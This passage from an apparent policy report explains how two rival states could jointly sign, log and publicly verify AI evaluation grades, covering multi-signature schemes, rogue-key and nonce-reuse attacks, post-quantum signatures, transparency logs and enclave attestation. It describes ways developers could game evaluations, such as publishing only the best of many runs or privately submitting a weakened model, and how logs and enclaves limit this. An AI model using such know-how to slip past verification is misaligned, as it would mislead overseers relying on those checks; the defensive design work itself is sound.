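2. **Nonces.** Each party picks a secret random number, called a nonce, for this signature only. A picks 4 and sends B 2⁴ = 16. B picks 6 and sends A 2⁶ = 64, which leaves 18. The joint nonce value is 16 × 18 = 288, which leaves 12.
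3. **Challenge.** Both hash the joint nonce value, the joint public key and the result statement to get a number called the challenge. Suppose it is 4.
4. **Shares.** Each party adds its nonce to the challenge times its secret key, modulo 11. A gets 4 + 4 × 3 = 16, which leaves 5. B gets 6 + 4 × 5 = 26, which leaves 4.
5. **Signature.** The shares add up to 9. The joint signature consists of the joint nonce value, 12, and this sum.
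6. **Check.** An outsider calculates 2⁹ = 512, which leaves 6, and 12 × 3⁴ = 972, which also leaves 6. The signature is valid.

The two sides match because the exponent on the left is the sum of the nonces plus the challenge times the sum of the secret keys, and the right side produces the same exponent from public values. In this tiny group anyone could find a secret key by looking through the list, so real groups have about 2²⁵⁶ elements or more. The challenge must come from a hash, because a forger who could choose it in advance could construct a signature without any secret key.

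Whoever collects the shares can also check them one at a time. For A's share, 2⁵ and 16 × 8⁴ both leave 9 when divided by 23. In the example evaluation, the enclave would check the shares, since A and B sign all five possible grades before the run. A and B must not send the shares to each other, or the party that received the last one would have valid joint signatures on all five grades before the test started.

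A signature share is poor evidence in a dispute. Blockchain Commons says MuSig2 provides accountability because each participant's contribution can be verified, but this helps only people who know which nonce values the parties really exchanged. B could invent a share for A and then compute nonce values that fit it. If A denied having taken part in an unfinished signature, a journalist couldn't tell from the share who was lying, but could if A had given an ordinary signature.

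### Stealing the joint key

Multiplying the public keys together, as in step 1, is unsafe if one party can choose its key after seeing the other's. Suppose B has seen A's public key, 8. B keeps the secret key 5, whose public key is 9, but announces 4 as its public key. The joint public key is then 9, because 8 × 4 = 32, which leaves 9 when divided by 23, and B alone knows the matching secret key.

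B can then sign for both. With nonce 6 and challenge 4, it produces the nonce value 18 and the sum 4. An outsider calculates 2⁴ = 16 and 18 × 9⁴, which also leaves 16, and accepts the signature as joint, although A has never seen it. Cryptographers call this a rogue-key attack.

In a real group, B would not know the secret key that matches the rogue public key it announced. A can therefore detect a rogue key by demanding a proof of possession, which is a signature on B's name and public key made with the matching secret key.

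MuSig2 prevents the attack without an extra proof. It raises each public key to a power before multiplying:

joint key = (A's key)^a × (B's key)^b

Both exponents, a and b, come from a hash that covers the two public keys. To cancel out A's key, B would need to know a and b before choosing its own key, but any change to its key changes both. A and B could use either defence. Since each must inspect the other's key before signing the policy, a proof of possession would add little work.

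### Nonces and parallel signing

A party that uses a nonce twice gives away its secret key. Suppose A uses the nonce 4 again with the challenge 7. Its share is 4 + 7 × 3 = 25, which leaves 3. Anyone who has both shares can subtract them to remove the nonce:

(3 − 5) / (7 − 4) = −2/3

Modulo 11, −2 is the same as 9, and 9/3 = 3, which is A's secret key.

A signer can reuse a nonce by accident. Blockstream's *MuSig2* describes a signer who backs up a hard drive in the middle of a signing session, finishes the session, then restores the backup and finishes the session again. The two signatures share a nonce and reveal the signer's secret key. A and B each keep a second hardware module in another building, so each would have to make sure that its second module never resumed a session copied from the first.

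Ordinary Ed25519 signatures avoid the problem by calculating the nonce from the secret key and the message, so that a new message always gets a new nonce. In joint signing this makes things worse. B could claim that the connection had failed and ask to sign the same statement again. A would arrive at the same nonce, but B would send a different one, which would change the joint nonce value and therefore the challenge. B would then have two shares from A with one nonce. For this reason, the IRTF's *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST* (2022), a draft from an internet research body, requires random nonces. (They can't smuggle out anything learned during an evaluation if A and B sign before it starts.)

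Signing several statements at once creates another danger. Nick, Ruffing and Seurin note in *MuSig2* that other researchers had broken every earlier two-round scheme of this type that did not use pairings, a kind of mathematical function. The attacker opens many sessions with an honest signer and sees the signer's nonces before choosing its own. By choosing them carefully, the attacker can combine the signer's responses into a valid signature on a message the signer never approved.

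The worked example has this weakness because each party sends only one nonce value. In MuSig2, each party sends two per signature and combines them using a hash that covers everyone's nonce values and the message. If B changes its nonce values, A's effective nonce also changes, in a way B can't control. A and B would have five sessions open in every round, one for each outcome. That is probably too few for the known attack, but they would have no reason to take the risk.

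### FROST and BLS

FROST is a threshold version of Schnorr's scheme that divides one secret key among the members using only school algebra. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), published as RFC 9591, specifies it for several groups and hash functions.

The joint secret key in the example, 8, is the value at zero of the line f(z) = 8 + 2z, modulo 11. A receives f(1) = 10, B receives f(2) = 1, and a neutral body N receives f(3) = 3. Any two of these points determine the line and so the key. A and B, for example, would calculate 2 × 10 − 1 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11. One point alone fits every possible key equally well. When signing, the parties never assemble the key. Each multiplies its part by its weight (2 for A and −1 for B when those two sign) while calculating its signature share, and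 the shares add up to an ordinary Schnorr signature.

Signing takes two rounds, one for nonce values and one for signature shares. Reusing a nonce is as dangerous as it is in MuSig2. One invalid share makes the signature invalid, although the others can tell who sent it and try again without that member. A dealer could create the key and hand out its parts, but would then know the whole key, so parties like A and B would need another protocol to generate the parts jointly.

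There is good evidence that both schemes are secure if the underlying mathematics holds. *How to Prove Schnorr Assuming Schnorr* (Crites, Komlo and Maller, 2021) develops a common framework for security proofs that allows any number of parallel sessions, and applies it to an optimised version of FROST.

BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, need no nonces. The signer turns the message into a group element h and raises it to the power of the secret key. With the keys from the example, A publishes h³ and B publishes h⁵, and anyone can multiply them to get h⁸, the signature for the joint key. An outsider checks it with a pairing, which can confirm that the same secret exponent takes the generator to the joint public key and h to the signature. Each message has only one valid signature, so a signer has no random choices in which to hide data. BLS needs the same protection against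 rogue keys as Schnorr's scheme does.

| Scheme | Messages between signers | Signature size | Security depends on | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Ed25519 signatures | None | 128 bytes | Discrete logarithms (finding the exponent) | A program checks only one of them |
| MuSig2 | Two rounds | 64 bytes | A stronger assumption about discrete logarithms | A reused nonce reveals a key |
| FROST | Two rounds, after a joint key set-up | About 64 bytes | A stronger assumption about discrete logarithms | A reused nonce reveals a member's part of the key |
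| BLS multi-signature | None | 48 bytes in a common version | Discrete logarithms and pairings | A rogue key gets through because nobody asked for proof |

### Who can block and who can collude

The choice of who must sign affects A and B more than the choice of scheme does.

| Required signatures | Who can block a result | Who can publish a false one |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Either party, by refusing the round | A and B together |
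| A, B and the enclave | Either party, by refusing the round; anyone who can switch off the enclave | A and B together, if they also break the enclave or forge its attestation |
| Any two of A, B and a neutral body N | Any two, by refusing | Any two |

If only A and B sign, an outsider can't rule out that they agreed on a false grade. Even if A and B are rival states, both might want a third state to believe that A's model is harmless. Requiring the enclave's signature as well makes this collusion much harder, because A and B would also have to compromise the enclave's hardware.

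The enclave's signature should stay separate from the others. The enclave generates a new key every time it starts, so a joint key that included it would change every round. Outsiders would also still have to check the attestation for the enclave's key even if the signatures were merged.

The enclave is a third signer, but during a round it also holds A's and B's signatures, so a thief who breaks into the enclave alone can forge that round's grade.

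Under the two-of-three arrangement, no party can block a result alone, much as the IAEA's Board can report a violation without the state's consent. But A and B each now run the risk that N, the third keyholder, will side with the other. Stolen keys are also a bigger threat. If a thief has a 1 per cent chance of stealing each key in a given year, independently of the others, his chance of getting both A's and B's keys is 0.01 per cent. With three keys, his chance of getting at least two is about 0.03 per cent.

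A better arrangement requires the enclave's signature as well as signatures from any two of A, B and N. A and N could then publish a grade over B's objection, but they could not invent one without breaking the enclave. N would never see the model, the questions or the answers, so A and B would have to trust it much less than they would have to trust an inspector. N could sign in place of a party whose signature was missing, but it could not supply a missing question file. All three should use ordinary separate signatures so that everyone can see who refused to sign.

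A and B have no such body, so they require their own two signatures and the enclave's.

### Signatures that have to last

A grade expires after 90 days, but people may still argue about it decades later. Anyone who can forge A's and B's signatures in 2045 can produce a false result dated 2027. A large enough quantum computer could forge them with Shor's algorithm, which quickly finds discrete logarithms and factors large numbers. Such a computer would break Ed25519, MuSig2, FROST and BLS, which rely on discrete logarithms, and RSA, an older scheme that relies on factoring.

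Encryption is more urgent, because an eavesdropper can record A's model on its way to the enclave today and decrypt it later with a quantum computer, which would make the leakage budget irrelevant. A and B should send their files using ML-KEM, the American standard for quantum-resistant key agreement, combined with an older method so that an eavesdropper has to break both.

ML-DSA is the main quantum-resistant standard for signatures. Its security rests on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in thousands of dimensions. A signature at its highest security level, ML-DSA-87, takes 4,627 bytes, 72 times as many as Ed25519. The extra size matters to websites that send signatures with every connection, but hardly to two governments that publish 12 results a year.

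The older schemes may be weaker than people thought. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography, after AI companies disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes a joint statement by US agencies that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name the affected systems.

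In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, the groups most widely used for short signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than expected. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for omits RSA but includes Ed25519's family, pairing-based cryptography and every curve except the larger P-384 and P-521. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3,072 bits, so the list might look the same without a new attack.

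Garrett (2026), who stresses that he is not a cryptographer, notes a detail of NSA policy in *What do we do with keys?* that supports Valsorda's view. Both 2,048-bit RSA and the common 256-bit curve P-256 fall outside the NSA's guidance, but the agency still tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in old systems and makes no such exception for P-256, which people had considered stronger.

Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with P-256. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) reports that Mozilla's cryptographers wrote that nobody had told them the details, but that they assumed a substantial advance against at least one widely used system. Neither company confirmed a break. Martin (2026) points out in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that Google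 may simply be following the NSA's guidance.

The public evidence is inconclusive, but A and B can avoid 256-bit curves with almost no downside. Avoiding them rules out MuSig2 as specified for Bitcoin, the usual form of BLS and most standard versions of FROST.

A and B also need to check how the hardware maker signs its attestations, because anyone who could forge one could pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave and receive both secret files. Intel's TDX, which protected the enclave in the 2026 pilots, has relied on P-256 keys, while AMD's SEV-SNP uses P-384. Until the facts are clearer, A and B should choose hardware whose attestations don't depend on a 256-bit curve.

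### The lattice results of November 2026

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published an attack on structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA. The regular patterns in these lattices make keys smaller and calculations faster, but the attack exploits them. It requires a quantum computer.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by an expert panel that Anthropic had briefed, gives the running time as roughly

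n^(poly(k) · log n)

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. But ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by increasing k, which makes the attack rapidly more expensive. The panel estimates that even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need.

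The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but nobody knows whether a better version will threaten real keys. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), thinks the answer may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the resources that a larger k requires. According to Otto, Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run.

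Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told people already using ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. On 3 December, after the NSA's warning, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them. The two positions are compatible because Ryan was addressing people who had already moved. The review group recommends using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems that can replace an algorithm quickly.

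### Joint signatures with ML-DSA

A and B can each sign with ML-DSA today, but merging their signatures into one is difficult. An ML-DSA signer adds a secret nonce to a challenge times a secret key, using long lists of small numbers. Some results would reveal information about the key, so the signer discards them and retries with a new nonce. At the highest security level, this takes nearly four attempts on average. If two signers each had to get a safe result on the same attempt, they would need about 15. They must also ensure that the discarded attempts reveal nothing.

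Researchers have built threshold schemes for small groups that produce signatures ordinary ML-DSA software accepts, but none is yet a standard. NIST is inviting teams to submit threshold schemes for public study, and scheduled a third set of preview talks for 30 September and 6–7 October 2026. A and B have little reason to wait for a standard, since separate signatures already give them what they need.

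An agreement meant to last for years should also avoid new designs and use signature schemes that many people have already tried to break. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that an AI model had helped find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer lattice-based signature scheme that was not yet protecting any production systems.

### Choosing a scheme

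MuSig2 makes sense where space is expensive, as on a blockchain, and the result matters for only a few months, though its users should first wait until the status of 256-bit curves is clearer. FROST suits a large panel, for example 20 laboratories of which any 14 may certify a result, especially if the members want to hide who signed. Its version for the larger curve Ed448 avoids the 256-bit problem but is still vulnerable to quantum computers. BLS is convenient for hundreds of signers who can't easily exchange messages, but it is a poor choice for a new system because of the NSA's list.

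Separate quantum-resistant signatures are best when there are only a few parties and the results must last. A and B can also add a second signature with SLH-DSA, a standard whose security depends only on hash functions, to protect against a future attack on lattices. This adds hardly any new assumptions, because their commitments and the enclave's measurement already depend on hashes. SLH-DSA signatures are large and slow to produce, but each party signs only five statements a month.

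With all these signatures, a 239-byte result statement grows to about 74 kilobytes, or less than a megabyte a year. Both schemes produce signatures of fixed length, so the five outcomes remain the same size. A and B add this rule:

16. **Signatures.** A result is valid only if Party A, Party B and the enclave have signed the same 239 bytes. Each party signs with both ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA at its highest security level, using keys listed in this policy. The enclave signs with ML-DSA-87 in its non-random form, using the key named in the run approval. No party or outside body may replace a missing signature.

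## Publishing signed results in a log that cannot be quietly changed

The signatures on a result prove that A, B and the enclave approved those 239 bytes, but they don't rule out the existence of other results. A could post `25-49` on its website and leave out the `50-74` that followed a month later. It could remove its own refusal of a round from the record, or send one history to B and another to a third state. Everything anyone saw would still have valid signatures. B could publish what was missing, but it might have reasons to keep quiet, such as a trade deal.

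A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which anyone can detect a deleted or altered entry. If A and B must also announce each run in the log before it starts, outsiders can see when a result is missing.

### How choosing among runs produces a good grade

By the earlier calculation, a model that would pass 52 per cent of all suitable questions has about a 20 per cent chance of scoring below the cut at 50 on a random set of 400. Suppose A could test this model on five fresh sets and publish only the lowest grade. The chance of at least one favourable grade is

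1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

Outsiders would then see the lower grade two times out of three, even though the model's true rate is above the cutoff. If all five grades were public, they would most likely see one low grade among four higher ones and suspect the low one was due to chance.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, mentioned earlier, describes an AI company that selected the best of 27 private variants in this way. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of a favourable result, 27 independent attempts would produce at least one 99.8 per cent of the time. Real variants also differ in skill, so that figure doesn't describe the actual case, but a developer who publishes only the best of 27 scores will usually publish one that is partly due to luck.

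A and B's policy already requires the enclave to release every grade, but outsiders still need a way to check that they have seen every round.

### A log with four entries

Suppose the log contains the policy (entry 1), the approved measurement (entry 2), the approval for a run (entry 3) and that run's result (entry 4). The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left:

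```
         root
        /    \
       P      Q
      / \    / \
     a   b  c   d
     |   |  |   |
     1   2  3   4
```

With H for the hash function, the steps are:

- a = H(0, entry 1), and likewise for b, c and d
- P = H(1, a, b) and Q = H(1, c, d)
- root = H(1, P, Q)

Cryptographers call this a Merkle tree. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) requires the 0 and 1 at the front. Without them, an operator could join a and b into one string and pass it off as a single entry whose hash is P.

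An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose a journalist has the result and a checkpoint. The operator sends her c and P. She hashes the result to get d, combines c and d to get Q, and then combines P and Q. If the output matches the root in the checkpoint, the result is in the log. To cheat, the operator would have to find a different text that led to the same root, which is infeasible.

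The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the journalist saved a checkpoint before the result came out, when the log had three entries. At that time c had no partner, so the root was H(1, P, c). The operator now sends her P, c and d, and she checks that

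- H(1, P, c) is the old root
- H(1, P, H(1, c, d)) is the new root.

The same P and c lead to both roots, so the first three entries are unchanged. If the operator had altered the policy in the meantime, P would differ and no three hashes would pass both checks. For a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

A and B will add only about 40 entries a year, so any reader can download the whole log and recompute the root. A and B need the short proofs mainly for outside organisations that monitor the log without reading its entries.

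### Split views and witnesses

A consistency proof doesn't help against a split view, in which the operator keeps two trees and always shows a given reader the same one. Suppose A runs the log and has refused a round without justification. It shows B a tree that includes the refusal and shows a third state one that leaves it out. B has no reason to complain, because its view is complete, and the third state gets valid proofs for everything it sees.

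If B and the third state compared checkpoints for the same number of entries, they would find two different roots, both signed by A, which would prove that A had cheated. Witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness is an independent server that stores the last checkpoint it signed for a log. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new checkpoint and a consistency proof. The witness signs the new checkpoint only if the proof shows that the new tree extends the old one, and readers reject any checkpoint that too few witnesses have signed.

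Witnesses take few resources to run because they store one checkpoint per log and never need the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that, for the same reason, they can't check whether the entries are legitimate. A witness would sign a log in which half of A and B's results were missing, so somebody else has to read the entries.

The number of signatures readers require determines how many witnesses must cheat for two different trees to be accepted. If readers require k out of n, the two trees need 2k signatures, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* demonstrates the method on a directory of encryption keys and requires two of three witnesses, so one dishonest witness is enough. One of the three belongs to Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, which also runs the log. Geomys could pair its witness with Google's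 for one tree and with the VPN company Mullvad's for the other, and neither Google nor Mullvad would notice. That hardly matters in a demonstration, but A and B should assume that a party's own witness will help it cheat.

An operator can also hide new entries by showing everyone an old checkpoint. Valsorda recommends checking the date in the witnesses' signatures to prevent this.

### Thirteen years of Certificate Transparency

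The longest trial of these methods has been on the web. Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites. If one of them gives a thief a certificate for a bank's address, browsers will trust the thief's copy of the bank's site. Certificate Transparency, first specified in 2013 as RFC 6962, puts certificates in public logs so that the bank can find the false one. The second version, RFC 9162 by Laurie and colleagues, formally replaces the first, but working logs have followed the 2013 design or a newer, cheaper one.

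Before Certificate Transparency logs existed, false certificates usually went unnoticed. The logs don't stop anyone from issuing them, but according to Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), browsers stopped trusting several certificate authorities because of what the logs revealed.

Ayer also describes how one flipped bit forced a log called Yeti 2022 to close. On 30 June 2021, his monitoring service calculated a root for the first 65,569,149 entries that didn't match the one the log had signed. A hardware error or a cosmic ray had changed one bit of one entry's hash. The operator couldn't repair the log, because that would have required either a certificate that matched the wrong hash or a second root for the same number of entries. Web users noticed nothing, because browsers require each certificate to have receipts from several logs.

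Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of which ended the log. None of the causes he lists is an operator deliberately rewriting the log's history. The most common problems came from a design in which a log immediately returned a signed promise to add a certificate and then, by convention, had 24 hours to add it. Logs missed the deadline in five cases and never added the certificate in six.

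In 2016 an operator used a real log's key for a test log, so one key signed two inconsistent trees. Outsiders cannot distinguish this from a split view. A and B should therefore use a separate log with a separate key for their rehearsals. They should also keep two real logs and treat an entry as published only when they have its inclusion proof, not just a promise to include it.

The original design was expensive as well as fragile. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, was paying nearly a million dollars a year to run its logs, with 7 to 10 terabytes in each database. The newer logs store the tree as ordinary files called tiles. A full tile holds 256 hashes or entries and never changes, so a simple web server can deliver it. The newer logs also wait until a certificate is in the tree before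 they respond to its submission. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its old logs in February 2026, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page now lists only the new kind. According to the security publisher Feisty Duck, one tiled log costs about $10,000 a year to run, and A and B's log would be far smaller.

Certificate Transparency, by Laurie and colleagues, doesn't specify any protection against split views. Readers therefore have to trust each log to show everyone the same entries, which A and B can't accept.

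### Software logs in 2026

Sigstore, an open-source project, applies the same idea to software by recording developers' release signatures in a public log called Rekor. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a tool that alerts developers when someone signs under their identity, which may be the first evidence of a break-in. A and B need the same alert, because a run approval that A doesn't recognise means somebody has used A's key.

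Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a tiled version of Rekor that starts a new log each year, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* lists witnessing as a built-in feature. Sigstore originally planned to move everyone to the new version automatically, but it has kept the old one as the default because the new version requires changes to existing programs and the move to quantum-resistant cryptography will require more changes. Users can already opt in to the new version.

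Sigstore advises users to store each inclusion proof with the signed file, because old yearly logs stop accepting entries and their servers may eventually disappear. A and B should do the same, so that someone in 2045 can still check a result from 2027.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, is working on a common framework called SCITT. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes its architecture, which is meant to let logs for different kinds of products work together. It became RFC 9943 in June 2026. The companion document that defines how programs communicate with such a log was still with the editors that summer, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*.

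The SCITT architecture covers statements with a single issuer, but A and B's results have three signers. One party could submit the whole signed bundle as its own statement, since the signatures inside stay valid no matter who submits it. A and B would still need their own rule that a result with a missing signature doesn't count.

### Logging the software inside an enclave

An attestation can't rule out a back door in the software, so *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes that reviewers sign statements about the code they have inspected and that logs make these statements public. The reviewers can be the company's own staff, outside experts with special access, or anyone else.

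Companies currently disclose very different amounts of information. According to the framework, Intel publishes the TDX software with extensive documentation and reproducible builds, while AMD's published SEV firmware lacks even basic documentation. Amazon released an outside audit of its Nitro system, but no technical mechanism proves that its data centres use the audited design.

Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud service that processes data from users' phones, shows that a log proves little on its own. Google publishes hashes of the service's programs in a ledger before they handle any traffic. It also hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises 100 person-days of that work and concludes that the design protects users well against a rogue employee but not against a decision by Google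 as a whole.

Their examination of the log was not exhaustive, but it found several gaps:

- Only Google and auditors it admits to its internal systems could verify whether anyone had compromised the service's components.
- The instructions didn't explain how to tell a genuine signing key from a malicious one, so a check could succeed with either.
- Google's demonstration skipped the check that entries were in Rekor.
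- The recipe for one identifier joined three fields with spaces, so "alice bob" followed by "charlie" gave the same hash as "alice" followed by "bob charlie".

A and B avoided the last mistake by giving every field in the result statement a fixed length. Anderson and colleagues also describe a checking tool that repeated whatever text it received, so an attacker could make it display a false confirmation. Google says it has fixed the tool and plans to let outside experts inspect attestations.

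A hash in a log is useful to outsiders only if they can get the software it was computed from. A and B should therefore publish the source code of everything in the measured software, so that anyone can rebuild it, and log the source code's hash next to the measurement. A's private code for running the model can stay out of the measured software by entering the enclave as part of A's committed file, where the sandbox confines it.

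### Announcing each run

Schnabl and colleagues also use a log. Their enclave publishes the result of an audit there with its attestation, which users can later compare with the model that answers them. That entry comes after the run, so it can't reveal a run that somebody stopped halfway. A and B make entries earlier:

| When | Entry | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | The policy, with both signatures | The parties fixed the rules and cuts in advance |
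| Before the first round and after any update | The measurement and the hash of the source code | The enclave runs the published software |
| The same day | Each proposal or refusal of a round | Who is holding up the testing |
| Before the enclave receives any secret file | The run approval | A result is due at a stated time, for stated files |
| At the release time | The result statement with all its signatures | The grade, or `no result` |

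Certificate authorities can do something similar: they may log a "precertificate" to announce a certificate before they issue it.

If only the parties were responsible for logging the run approval, they could agree to skip it. The enclave should therefore refuse secret files until it has an inclusion proof for the run approval, with enough witness signatures. It can check this proof offline. Valsorda added a log, privacy protection and witness checks to his directory in under 500 lines of code, using existing libraries.

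The log could contain two approvals for round 3, and an inclusion proof for one wouldn't reveal the other. But A and B's log is small enough for the enclave to read in full and reject a repeated round number. The operator can't give the enclave an old copy, because that copy wouldn't contain the new approval. The enclave can also count the earlier rounds and stop when the leakage budget runs out, which it couldn't do safely with a file on the operator's disk.

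A host can still switch off the enclave during a run. The log will then contain an approval with no result, and everyone will know when the result was due. The log won't show whether the host cut the power on purpose.

These measures don't reveal runs made outside the system. A can test 50 versions of its model in private on its own questions and submit the one that scores lowest. A and B could also agree to use different software that doesn't check the log. The record would still have consecutive round numbers. Outsiders can ignore any result that isn't in the log, as browsers do with certificates that lack receipts. This makes an unlogged result useless as publicity, but A can still use what it learned from the run.

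### What entries give away

Log entries are permanent, so A and B have to consider what each entry reveals. If A proposed a round whenever it finished a new model, competitors could follow its training schedule. The parties therefore start a round on the first Monday of every month, whether or not the model has changed. A uses a new random string in each commitment, so outsiders can't tell whether it has submitted the same file again. However, rounds on an unchanged model also use up the leakage budget.

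Everyone knows who A and B are, but a log shared by many companies might have to hide their names. Ordinary hashing wouldn't hide them well enough, because company names are easy to guess. Valsorda had this problem with email addresses and used a verifiable random function. This is a kind of hash that only the holder of a private key can compute, but anyone can check with the public key. The log's operator can then tell an authorised reader which entries belong to a company, and the reader can confirm it.

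Free text is risky in a permanent record because nobody can remove it. A party might publish a secret question as "evidence" for refusing a round, and any correction would have to be a new entry. The log should therefore hold only a hash of the evidence, with the document stored elsewhere. Valsorda warns that the operator must save the original before logging its hash, because others can't tell a lost document from a hidden one.

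Parties can temporarily hide the timing or outcome of a test by using sealed entries, where they log a commitment now and publish its contents later. If they add one sealed entry every month, with or without a test, the number of tests also stays hidden until they open the entries. A party may refuse to open an embarrassing entry, so both parties must hold the contents and the policy must set an opening date. A and B don't use sealed entries for grades, because a grade expires after 90 days and a long delay would leave outsiders without a current grade.

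### Logs and witnesses between rivals

Neither A nor B would trust the other to run the only log, since its operator could leave out a refusal and call it a technical fault. Each party therefore runs its own. A run approval must be in both logs before the enclave accepts any files, so that the enclave can't miss an earlier round. A party could block a run by not logging the approval, but it could already do that by not signing it. A refusal or result needs to be in only one log, so neither party can suppress it.

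A and B also need witnesses that will neither help them cheat nor stop the logs from working. Suppose there are seven witnesses, one from each party and five from elsewhere, and readers require five signatures on each tree. Two different trees would need ten signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, and A and B control only two. If those two stop signing, the other five are enough, as long as all of them are online.

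The five outside witnesses must also be independent of one another. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians run 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small computers designed for witnessing, but that Google's TrustFabric team is the only organisation backing them with its reputation. A rival of the United States would probably count all 15 as one witness. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* considers what would happen if a government ordered several witnesses to comply, and suggests recording checkpoints on a blockchain instead. That avoids having to choose witnesses, but Ethereum has relied on BLS signatures, which A and B have ruled out.

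Existing logs have the same problem with signatures. Many use Ed25519, and the Google programs that Anderson and colleagues reviewed had signatures based on P-256. Someone who could forge witness signatures could create a split view. He still couldn't change an entry under a root that readers had already saved, because the tree depends only on hashes. A and B can make use of this by printing each month's root, 64 characters long, in their official gazettes. They add two rules:

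17. **Public logs.** Each party runs a public log. The parties log this policy, the approved software, every proposal or refusal of a round, every run approval and every result. The enclave accepts secret files only if the run approval is in both logs, no earlier approval has the same round number, and the leakage budget allows the round. A refusal or result counts as published once it is in either log. If neither log contains a result 24 hours after the release time, the round counts as `no result`.

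18. **Witnesses.** A checkpoint is valid only if at least five of the seven witnesses named in this policy have signed it with ML-DSA-87. Each party names one witness, and the parties jointly choose five that are independent of both parties and of one another. Each log publishes a newly signed checkpoint every day, even if it has no new entries.

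## What an outsider can and cannot conclude from a signed result

Suppose a third state, C, has promised to hold back its own AI programme as long as A's models score below 50 per cent. In March 2027, A and B publish the grade `25-49`. C took no part in the test, and both signers might want C to hold back regardless of the true score. C downloads the policy, the 239-byte statement with its signatures, the enclave's attestation, the source code and both logs.

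### Six checks

1. C splits the statement into its ten fields, confirms that each holds a permitted value, and checks A's and B's signatures with the keys in the policy. Whoever controls those keys approved these bytes, and C has the two governments' word that the keys are theirs. The signatures are no evidence for the grade itself, because A and B signed statements for all five outcomes before the run.

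2. C traces the attestation's signature back to the hardware maker and confirms that the processor had current security updates and its memory protection switched on. The report must contain a hash of the enclave's public key, and the run approval must name the same key. C then uses this key to check the enclave's signature on the statement. C now has the hardware maker's word that a genuine enclave signed `25-49`.

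3. C builds the published source code on its own computers and compares the measurement with the one in the attestation. If they match, C knows which program produced the grade, and its engineers can read how that program counts passes. C relies here on its own work, the compiler and the maker's closed firmware.

4. C compares the two commitments with those in the run approval. They match, so A and B had fixed their files before the run, and the program that C has just read would not have graded any others. C still has to trust the hardware to have run that program correctly, and it learns nothing about what the files contain.

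5. C recomputes the root of each log, checks for five witness signatures, and looks for gaps in the round numbers. It then has the witnesses' word that other readers see the same history.

6. C confirms that the grade has not expired and that neither log contains a newer one. The grade is current under the policy, but C has only A's and B's judgement that 90 days is a safe period.

These checks are good at catching forgeries. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built an enclave that proves an AI agent's answer has passed through a particular safety filter. They tried altering the filter's code, the attestation and the answer, and their checks caught all 210 attempts. Checking an attestation took about five milliseconds, but rebuilding and reading the code would take C much longer.

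The rebuild may also be impossible if A and B rent their enclave from a cloud company. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, found that no cloud provider let customers verify everything that runs in an enclave that holds a whole virtual machine. According to its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the provider often supplies the first code that runs, which customers often cannot inspect. An enclave can also load more code after the processor has measured it, so the chain of checks has to cover that code too. A and B therefore need their own machines.

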